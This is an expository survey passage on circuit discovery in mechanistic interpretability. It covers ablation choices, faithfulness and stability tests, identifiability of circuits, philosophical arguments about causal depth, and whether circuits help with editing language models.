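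### Sensitivity to the ablation method

Miller and colleagues compared the methods behind seven published studies and found that no two were the same. They differed in whether they ablated nodes, edges or whole paths, which replacement values they used, and whether they treated token positions separately. For the "Mary" circuit, using activations from individual three-name sentences instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. The circuit also did better on sentences with one name order than on those with the other.

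The order of the arithmetic also affects a circuit's score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model's differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Taking the ratio for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Miller and colleagues found that taking the ratios first gave substantially higher scores for the "Mary" circuit, and that a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

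They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives a less worrying explanation for the most extreme scores. These tend to occur where the model shows little of the behaviour, so the denominator is small and a modest error becomes a huge percentage. This explains the outliers, but it does not show that the circuit is accurate on ordinary prompts, where Miller and colleagues also found a wide spread.

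The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a tiny transformer compiled to compute the proportion of "x" tokens seen so far. Their reference circuit included an edge that carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every input, so resample ablation, which replaces the edge's activation with one from another input, changes nothing, while zero ablation removes the information. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. ACDC had failed with corrupted inputs because its result was compared with a circuit that included this edge. When Miller and colleagues matched the reference circuit to the ablation, ACDC and two other search methods recovered it perfectly.

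Depth-one scores have most of the same sensitivities. Zhang and Nanda found that changing the corruption changes which single heads seem important. But a depth-one score is the result of one specified intervention, so getting a different result from another intervention doesn't make it wrong. The problem is more serious for someone who claims to have found *the* circuit for a task without saying which ablation defines it.

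### Statistical tests of published circuits

A faithfulness score has no natural pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced it with statistical tests that a circuit can pass or fail. Three of them are strict:

- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either side of 50%.
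- *Independence.* Once the researcher ablates the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- *Minimality.* Removing any edge of the circuit should do more damage than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
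| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "Mary" task, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the "Mary" circuit, and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness. Some of these edges may still be part of the mechanism, because their minimality test removes an edge while the rest of the circuit is intact. In the OR example, the full circuit would fail this test, although it passes Wang and colleagues' version. The "Mary" circuit includes eight backup heads by design, and a test like this is likely to count their edges as unnecessary.

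A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when the data don't reveal a difference, so a pass may also mean that the tests missed a real one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this would happen.

The published circuits did much better on a more lenient test. The "Mary" and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model, so they are far from arbitrary, though they fall short of the ideal. Ablating the circuit was a less reliable test, since ablating the whole model did less damage on these two tasks than ablating the circuit alone.

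A component can have exactly the effect measured by its depth-one score without belonging to a sufficient or minimal set, so these results are not evidence against depth-one scores.

### Would the same circuit come back?

The tests above take a circuit as given. Another test is to repeat the search with different prompts and check whether it finds the same edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced differences between searches to variation in the individual measurements. They patched each edge of GPT-2 small separately and recorded its exact effect on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

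These effects on the output are measured one at a time, before a circuit is assembled, so component probing has the same instability. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' results for whole heads, described in the previous section, also varied widely between prompts. A depth-one score reported without a measure of spread can therefore seem more consistent than it is.

An average can be reliable even when results vary between prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a circuit includes only the edges that score above a cutoff, so a small error can add or remove an edge whose score is close to it. A list that excludes components below a threshold has the same weakness, which researchers can avoid by publishing all the scores.

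To measure the effect on finished circuits, Méloux and colleagues redrew their prompts at random 100 times and reran the search each time. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average index of 0.799. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index under random redrawing is at least 0.8.

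The search settings mattered even more. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one configuration found a circuit with 28 edges and another found one with 10. The first disagreed with the full model on 19% of prompts and the second on 20%, but the two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Comparing error rates alone would not have revealed this difference.

Some of this instability comes from the estimates and can be fixed. Wu and colleagues multiply the slope at each step by the change in the activation during that step, whereas EAP-IG averages the slopes. Their method is more accurate when the activation changes unevenly. Circuits found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with this method as with EAP-IG, and often more.

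Even with better estimates, circuits differ between kinds of prompt. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing had a modest effect, but this does not necessarily conflict with Wu and colleagues' result. They did not paraphrase their agreement prompts, and they compared averages over whole data sets instead of circuits for single prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

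Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, took a different approach and kept only the parts of a circuit that are provably stable. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Make many smaller data sets by deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the search on each one.
3. Include a component if more than a share τ of the runs select it, and exclude it if more than τ of the runs omit it.
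4. Otherwise, make no decision about it.

The guarantee covers every data set that differs from the original by at most r added, deleted or substituted examples, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

An edited example can affect a run only if it survives the deletion. With r edits, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − pʳ, so the share of runs that select a component can change by no more than that. If p and τ are both 0.9, the formula gives r = 4. Four edits can lower the share by at most 0.34, from 0.9 to 0.56, which is still a majority. Five could lower it by as much as 0.41, to 0.49, and reverse the majority.

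In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy. The method also works for lists of neurons, so it can stabilize a depth-one result too. However, it does not establish that the stable parts are correct, and it may discard redundant mechanisms. For example, if a search picks chain C₁ on half of the smaller data sets and C₂ on the other half, neither chain reaches the threshold, and the certified circuit leaves out both.

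### Several mechanisms in one circuit

Instability can be a sign that a single circuit was the wrong thing to look for. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks in equal proportions and ran a standard search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One task was addition. The other, entity binding, required the model to recall which object was in which box. All of the circuits contained the top 5% of edges:

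| Prompts used for the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works for the other task, so the model seems to perform the two tasks differently. Yet the search on the mixture found one circuit that is faithful to both. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The faithfulness scores did not show that the search had combined two mechanisms.

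A circuit can also be faithful on one variant of a task but not on another. Rai and colleagues varied the syntax, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit was also faithful on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits was, and in 7 pairs, neither was. For entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the prompt scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

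The merging happens because the search averages scores over all the prompts before it chooses edges. Component probing also averages over prompts, so a depth-one list can mix components from different mechanisms too. In a deeper graph, merging can also create a route that no prompt uses in full. For example, if some prompts use A → B → output and others use B → C → output, the merged graph contains A → B → C → output, which has a depth of three although each mechanism has a depth of two. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts with similar edge scores before searching for a circuit in each group, and they treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

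### Different circuits with the same function

Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a task in which the model has to continue a sequence of arbitrary tokens that appeared earlier in the prompt. They divided the tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition. They then ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

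The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But edges that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also improved performance on the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also found different edges with the same function. The search probably keeps one of several interchangeable edges, as it did with OR gates.

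To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory. Direct ablations in six of these models confirmed that the rules used different components, and the tests detected structural and functional differences. The tests could still have missed a very small specialization by token frequency, or specialization at the level of individual features or token positions.

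The number of shared edges is a poor guide to whether two circuits do the same thing. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one. Testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative. Depth-one scores avoid one source of this ambiguity because a researcher measures every component in the intact model, so an earlier deletion cannot affect a later score. However, interchangeable components can all get low scores.

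### When incompatible circuits pass the same tests

More data would reduce sampling error, but it might not single out one explanation. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would determine it uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether circuits are identifiable in networks small enough to check every possibility.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit that fitted all of its activations.

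Starting from an algorithm also left the explanation ambiguous. The researchers took two ways of computing XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. To test a match, they swapped internal values between inputs and checked whether the network's output changed as it would if the network used that algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. These matches are stronger evidence of ambiguity than the 85 circuits, because the test changes the intermediate steps that a deeper explanation describes.

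As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. Choosing only the smallest circuits still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

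Language models have too many circuits to list, so nobody can repeat such a count in them. The count also relies on faithfulness alone, and some of the 85 circuits presumably contain others. Requiring completeness would rule out some of these candidates, as it ruled out C₁ in the OR example.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends more varied interventions when components are redundant. Suppose y = A OR B, and A and B are both 1 whenever the input is 1. One researcher claims that y depends only on A, another only on B, and a third on both. All three claims fit the ordinary outputs. Choosing the simplest claim would rule out the third, even though it is correct, and would not decide between the first two, which are equally simple. Setting A to 0 while B stays at 1 refutes the first claim, because y remains 1. Setting B to 0 while A stays at 1 refutes the second for the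 same reason.

When several circuits pass the available tests, the paper advises researchers to describe all of them instead of choosing one. It also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights, because several interpretability methods have produced plausible explanations of networks that had learned nothing. Vig and colleagues' comparison with a randomly initialized GPT-2 was an early check of this kind.

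Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on its purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model may accept any explanation that allows it. Claiming to have found the steps the model actually takes requires evidence against the alternatives. A single depth-one score does not raise this problem, because patching a given component with a given value on a given prompt has exactly one result. The problem arises when a researcher uses such scores to choose a set of components or draw arrows between them.

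## What depth adds to an explanation

Circuits take more work to find than lists of components, and they are harder to test. The usual reason for doing the work is that a list does not explain how a behaviour comes about. Mueller argues this with the hiker example: it would be odd to report that the hiker ducked and survived without mentioning the boulder. Likewise, he considers it a "catastrophic omission" to leave out how a model builds important intermediate representations from simpler ones. Written out in steps, the argument is:

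1. To explain how a behaviour comes about, one has to say what produces its causes and how those causes combine.
2. The effects of single components on the output do not settle what produces the components' activations or how the components combine.
3. A graph of depth one contains only such effects.
4. Therefore, a graph of depth one does not explain how the behaviour comes about.

Step 3 follows from the definition of component probing. Step 2 is easy to check, because one pair of networks with the same scores but different wiring proves it. Step 1 is a claim about explanation, and philosophers disagree about it.

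### Two networks with the same scores

Take two networks that each have four components, A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂. In both, A₁ = x₁, A₂ = x₂ and y = B₁ + B₂. Only the wiring in the middle differs:

- In the *straight* network, B₁ = A₁ and B₂ = A₂.
- In the *crossed* network, B₁ = A₂ and B₂ = A₁.

Both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so y falls from 2 to 0. In either network, noising any single component lowers y by 1, and denoising any single component raises it by 1, so the two networks get the same star. Comparing noising with denoising doesn't distinguish them either, because every interaction is zero.

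The difference appears when a researcher noises two components together:

| Components noised | Drop in y, straight | Drop in y, crossed |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ and B₁ | 1 | 2 |
| A₁ and B₂ | 2 | 1 |
| A₁ and A₂ | 2 | 2 |
| B₁ and B₂ | 2 | 2 |

In the straight network, A₁ acts only through B₁, so once B₁ is corrupted, corrupting A₁ as well causes no further loss. In the crossed network, A₁ acts through B₂, so the two losses add up. Someone with only the list of scores might add them and predict a drop of 2 from corrupting both A₁ and B₁, which would be right only for the crossed network.

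Several scans with well-chosen prompts can reveal some of the wiring, provided that prompts can change x₁ and x₂ separately. For example, if the corrupted prompt changes x₁ alone, noising B₁ changes the output by 1 in the straight network but has no effect in the crossed one, so an ordinary scan can distinguish them. But if both components read the same word, x₁ always equals x₂, and replacing any single component gives the same output in both networks. The researcher then has to change two components at once or measure B₁ directly.

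In this example, knowing the wiring doesn't help predict the output while all the components work normally, because both networks compute y = x₁ + x₂. The wiring matters when more than one component is disturbed, which an experimenter or an unfamiliar prompt can do. Suppose the equations for A₁ and B₁ hold only for the kind of text the researcher studied, and some unusual wording leaves both at 0 while the rest of the network works as before. The straight network then outputs 1 and the crossed network outputs 0.

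Step 2 is therefore true, at least for scores measured on a given set of prompts. But the arrows in a circuit don't show how causes combine either, as we saw with the AND and OR networks, so anyone who accepts step 1 in full should also regard most circuit diagrams as incomplete.

### Dependence and production

Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation, discussed earlier in connection with transitivity, supports step 1. In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall (2004) says that one event *depends* on another if the first would not have happened without the second, and that one event *produces* another if it helps to bring it about. Either relation can hold without the other. For example, if Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have, her throw produces the breaking, but the breaking does not depend on her throw.

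Hall illustrates the opposite case with an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and in June lightning sets it on fire. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May, leaving nothing to burn in June. The June fire depends on the rain, but the rain does not help produce it. Hall calls this *double prevention*, since the rain prevented the May fire, which would have prevented the June fire.

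Ablation and patching test for dependence. If explaining how a behaviour comes about means describing what produces it, a scan measures the wrong relation. Hall also holds that the process connecting two events, and the laws governing that process, determine whether one produces the other. Suzy's throw breaks the bottle whether or not Billy is ready to throw too. But an ablation score changes with the backups available. For example, when the regular name movers are removed, the backup name movers compensate for most of the damage.

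Hall's explanation of why production and dependence usually go together also supports tracing each step. Suppose Suzy breaks a window with a rock. If she hadn't thrown it, her hand would have dropped and brushed a switch, setting off a catapult that would have thrown a brick at the same window. The breaking therefore does not depend on her throw. But it does depend on the rock being in mid-air, which in turn depends on her throw. When one event produces another, a chain of such dependences usually connects them, even if the last event does not depend on the first. A researcher who measures each step can therefore find a producer that an end-to-end test misses.

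His analysis of production resembles the tests that researchers apply to circuits. A set of events at one moment is sufficient for a later event if the later event would still have happened had nothing else occurred at that moment. The set is minimally sufficient if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. In the simplest cases, each earlier moment has exactly one minimally sufficient set, and its members are the producers of the later event. Tests of faithfulness and minimality similarly check whether a circuit's components are sufficient for a behavior and whether all of them are needed.

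Hall needed one more condition. If one set contains the producers at an early moment and another contains those at a later moment, tracing the later set back must lead to every member of the early set and to nothing else. Faithfulness and minimality don't check for this. The succession feature that had no incoming edges in its circuit would fail the condition, because tracing the feature back led to components that the circuit had left out. However, Hall's analysis is about events that either happen or don't, so applying it to activations requires a rule for what counts as an event.

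The argument for depth cannot rest on production alone, though. The S-inhibition heads in the "Mary" circuit supply none of the answer's content. They keep the name movers from attending to "John", which would have drawn attention away from "Mary". This looks like double prevention, although it is a less clear case than the rain example because the S-inhibition heads do send a signal that the name movers receive. If only production counted as explanatory, the explanation might omit the heads that determine which name the model copies. An attribution graph with frozen attention weights is close to a map of production, and it does omit them.

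Hall doesn't draw that conclusion. He considers production more central, but he counts dependence as a kind of causation partly because of its role in explanations and decisions. Others question whether there are two relations at all. Strevens, in *Causal Reality*, proposes that there is a single kind of causal "stuff" and two levels of talk about it. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, concludes that none of the main accounts fully analyses causation, although some can complement each other. Whatever the answer, the case for depth rests only on the weaker claim that a chain of dependences contains information that an end-to-end dependence lacks, which the straight and crossed networks show.

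The mechanist account of explanation, which is influential in the philosophy of biology and neuroscience, supports step 1 more directly. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, apply it to language models, drawing on Carl Craver and other philosophers of science. On this account, a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, how they interact and how their organization produces the behaviour. A ranked list of heads identifies only the parts. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues write in their survey that finding influential components is not enough for mechanistic understanding.

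This argument may succeed only by definition, since step 1 is trivially true if "explaining how" means "describing a mechanism". Mueller wants the field to define a mechanism as a causal chain from input to behaviour, but that definition would not exclude a graph of depth one. The path from the sentence through a copying head to "Mary" is a chain with one component in the middle, so a star is a collection of short mechanisms.

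Millière and Buckner point out that detail alone doesn't explain a language model's behavior, because writing out the whole model as one mathematical function would not show why it does what it does in a particular context.

### Deep graphs and deep explanations

"Depth" has another meaning in the philosophy of science, which is easy to confuse with the depth of a graph. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, hold that an explanation shows how the outcome would change if its causes were different. They consider one explanation deeper than another if it remains correct under a wider range of changes.

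Their main example is a plant whose height depends on how much water and fertilizer it gets:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertilizer + error

This formula has no intermediate steps, and it fails under many conditions. For instance, pouring all the water on the plant on the last day of the season will not make it tall. Hitchcock and Woodward still count the formula as an explanation, though a shallow one, because it correctly predicts what some changes would do. By the same reasoning, a graph of depth one may still explain something, even if it does not explain *how* a behaviour comes about, as stated in Step 4.

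They describe several ways to deepen an explanation, and the most basic is to turn a background condition into a variable. Galileo's law of free fall, h = 4.9t² in metres and seconds, relates the height of a drop to the time it takes, but it holds only near the surface of the Earth. Newton's laws include the planet's mass and radius as variables, so they also cover a drop on Mars.

Hitchcock and Woodward call this the horizontal dimension of an explanation. Adding earlier causes or intermediate steps, such as the weather that watered the plant or the growth processes inside it, extends the explanation vertically. They regard extending an explanation in either dimension as an improvement. Graph depth measures only the vertical dimension, so a deep graph can give a shallow explanation, and vice versa.

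A good example is the formula from the "Mary" task, 2.31p + 0.99t, which relates the S-inhibition heads' position and name signals to the logit difference. Its graph has depth one because it relates the heads' joint output to the answer, but the formula has the same form as the plant formula and covers six conditions. A single patching score covers one condition, the replacement the researcher tried. A long chain can also be shallow in this sense if researchers have tested each edge with only one kind of replacement on one kind of sentence.

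Covering more systems does not by itself make an explanation deeper. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals from snails to humans and the other in a single species of snail. The explanation of the first circuit is not deeper just because more animals have it. Likewise, finding the "Mary" chain in a larger model makes the explanation more widely applicable but does not deepen the explanation of GPT-2 small.

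Extra steps in a graph deepen an explanation when they reveal a condition on which the behaviour depends. An edge that only passes a value along adds very little. For example, someone who knows only that the name movers copy a name has no reason to expect them to fail. Tracing their attention back to the heads that detect repetition suggests that the model will make mistakes when both names repeat, and it does make more mistakes in that case.

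A deeper explanation can also be less accurate. Hitchcock and Woodward observe that in biology and the social sciences, simple generalizations fitted to data often predict better within their range than deeper theories do. Similarly, a formula fitted to a few components could predict a model's answers on familiar prompts better than a circuit could.

### Depth depends on the choice of nodes

One objection to valuing depth is that researchers can give a graph almost any depth they like. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that every model fits a "trivial causal model" with one hidden variable, whose value is the model's output. At the other extreme, each neuron is a variable and each step is a simple operation such as a dot product. With fewer variables, each one needs a more complicated function. Mueller and colleagues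 rule out the trivial case by asking for the fewest *non-trivial* causes, because otherwise the whole network would count as a single cause.

If we merge B₁ and B₂ into one node B that holds both values, the straight and crossed networks have the same graph, in which A₁ and A₂ each point to B, and B points to y. This graph still has depth two, but it no longer shows whether the wiring is straight or crossed. Merging all four components reduces the depth to one.

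A poor choice of nodes can also make a graph deep without making it informative. For example, if each node is the entire residual stream, at all token positions, after one of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, then each node depends only on the one before it. The graph is a single chain of 12 edges, including the one to the output. It is three times as deep as the "Mary" circuit, but it is the same for every task.

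Comparing depths therefore makes sense only after fixing what counts as a node. Once the nodes are fixed, the edges are facts about the network. If B₁ and B₂ are separate nodes, noising two components reveals whether A₁ feeds B₁ or B₂. A coarser graph that merges B₁ and B₂ into one node cannot represent this difference.

Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the expected order, and the other two count to find duplicates. Sun and Toneva turned each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Under the trivial model, which has a single hidden variable, the sorting and counting transformers would look almost the same because they nearly always give the same answer.

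Sun and Toneva then compared the models' internal activations, using a score that runs from 0, when two groups of models can always be told apart, to 1, when they cannot be told apart. The sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the counting programs. The method detects that the models work differently, which is evidence that a deeper graph would have something to describe, but it does not identify the steps that graph would contain.

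Finer nodes do not necessarily make a graph more explanatory. *Explanatory Depth*, an article in *Philosophy of Science*, argues that explanations in other sciences can be deeper than those in fundamental physics. If that is right, a graph of attention heads could explain more than a graph of the individual multiplications inside them.

### The cost of extra steps

Each additional step makes an explanation longer. A list of scores for the heads in GPT-2 small has 144 entries, while a full record of the connections between them has a yes or no for each of 9,504 pairs.

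Mueller suggests that the best compromise between brevity and completeness may be the smallest set of features that shows whether a model is making the right decisions "in the right way". By this standard, a shallow graph is sometimes better. For example, to check whether a classifier relies on gender, it may be enough to find that a gender feature strongly affects its answer. If the feature's meaning is in doubt, the researcher must also find out what activates it.

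### Nodes that nobody can interpret

A deep graph is of little use to a reader who cannot tell what its nodes stand for. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David Udell and collaborators describe running into this problem when they used the sparse feature circuits method to explain how GPT-2 small completes ordinary phrases. They wanted each node and edge to add to the explanation as a reader traces the graph back from the answer. They argued that if the last node before the answer makes no sense, no earlier part of the graph can make up for it.

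The most important final feature for each of five prompts was interpreted by the tokens it promoted. This feature matched the model's top prediction for only two prompts: a feature for closing parentheses after "Copyright (C", and one for "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". Going one step further back did not help explain these predictions. For both prompts, the three strongest upstream features were two with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations, and two of the three were the same features in both cases.

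Five prompts are a small sample, and the team's labelling method may have made the early features look more obscure than they were, since a feature can work by influencing later features without promoting any recognizable token itself. Udell also reports that removing features with a clear meaning had sensible effects. The post concludes that circuits need features that span several layers, and it cites Anthropic's account of how its model Claude adds two-digit numbers as a success for that approach. The comparison is suggestive, but the experiment did not test whether spanning layers explains the difference.

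Mueller describes the same problem more generally. Methods that yield interpretable nodes tend to require either compute-intensive training or a hypothesis in advance, while more flexible methods often yield uninterpretable nodes.

This objection shows that depth is not sufficient for understanding. It does not favour graphs of depth one, since a list of uninterpretable features is no clearer than a chain of them. Some uses of a graph also don't require labels. For example, we can use the wiring to predict how much damage noising A₁ and B₁ together will do without knowing what either represents.

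### Which purposes need depth?

Mueller and colleagues distinguish three goals of interpretability research and give criteria for each. Their survey is about which kind of component to study, so the last column of this table is an inference from the arguments above.

| Goal | What counts as success | Need for a deeper graph |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a behaviour | A faithful account that people can understand, with few components and wide coverage | Yes, if the question is how the components get their values |
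| Checking a hypothesis | Behaviour changes as predicted when researchers intervene on a specific part | As much depth as the hypothesis has |
| Locating and editing | The edit works, carries over to new cases and has few side effects | Often none |

The straight and crossed networks illustrate the second row. If A₁ acts through B₁, noising both should lower performance by 1. A drop of 2 would refute this hypothesis, even though every single-component score is consistent with it.

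Software for applying circuits fits the last row. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that can find circuits with edge-based methods such as ACDC and edge attribution patching. The library then stores the result as one score per component and passes these scores to its tools for changing models. The pruning tool removes the lowest-scoring components, the compression tool keeps the highest-scoring ones at full precision, and the fine-tuning tool selects the highest-scoring ones for further training, all without using the edges between components.

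The wiring could still matter for pruning, because pruning removes many components at once. Suppose an engineer has to remove two of the four components in the straight network. All four have the same score, but removing A₁ and B₁ leaves y at 1, while removing A₁ and B₂ reduces it to 0. The engineer can avoid this mistake without drawing a graph by measuring the scores again after each removal. Once A₁ is gone, removing B₁ has no further effect. Repeated measurement can replace some knowledge of the wiring, but it requires more runs.

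For editing, even a location may be less useful than it seems. Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where an edit would succeed. More recent work suggests that whole circuits can be poor guides too, because training moves them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on arithmetic while trying to preserve its ability to answer science questions. They compared three approaches:

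- training all the model's weights
- training only the 800 components in the model's arithmetic circuit, where a component is one weight matrix in an attention head or MLP layer
- training 800 randomly chosen components, with the same balance of attention and MLP components

Training only the circuit gave better accuracy than training the whole model, but not substantially better than training random components, so the benefit apparently came from changing fewer weights. Chen and colleagues then took the circuit from a fully fine-tuned model and trained the same components in the original model. This raised accuracy considerably on both tasks. They concluded that a circuit found before training becomes outdated because the important components change as the model learns. Attention components changed more than MLP components.

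They use this difference to explain why earlier studies had more success with localization. Those studies mostly edited or erased factual knowledge, which depends largely on the more stable MLP layers. In their own test of erasing knowledge, the circuit did slightly better than random components on biology, with forgetting scores of 0.736 and 0.716. For induction, which relies on attention, the scores were 0.955 and 0.952. These gaps fit the explanation but are too small to be strong evidence for it.

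The study also tests the circuit's nodes more than its edges. Chen and colleagues used edges to find the circuit, but the training step needed only a list of components. The poor result therefore counts against using any fixed list of locations, whether it comes from a circuit or from component probing. It does not show whether knowing the edges would help someone choose a better place to edit.

Few studies directly compare edits chosen from a ranked list of components with edits chosen from a causal graph. *Mechanistic Unlearning* comes close, because it decides which components to edit by distinguishing between looking up a fact and extracting it. A fairer test would select the same number of weights with each method, then compare the edits on reworded prompts and unrelated tasks.

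The same goes for predicting what a model will do on new inputs, the purpose for which Mueller most clearly recommends including some local causes. One could give one group of researchers a list of components and another group a circuit, then ask both to predict the model's answers. The group with the list might do just as well on familiar prompts, but the group with the circuit should do better when prompts or ablations disturb several components at once.
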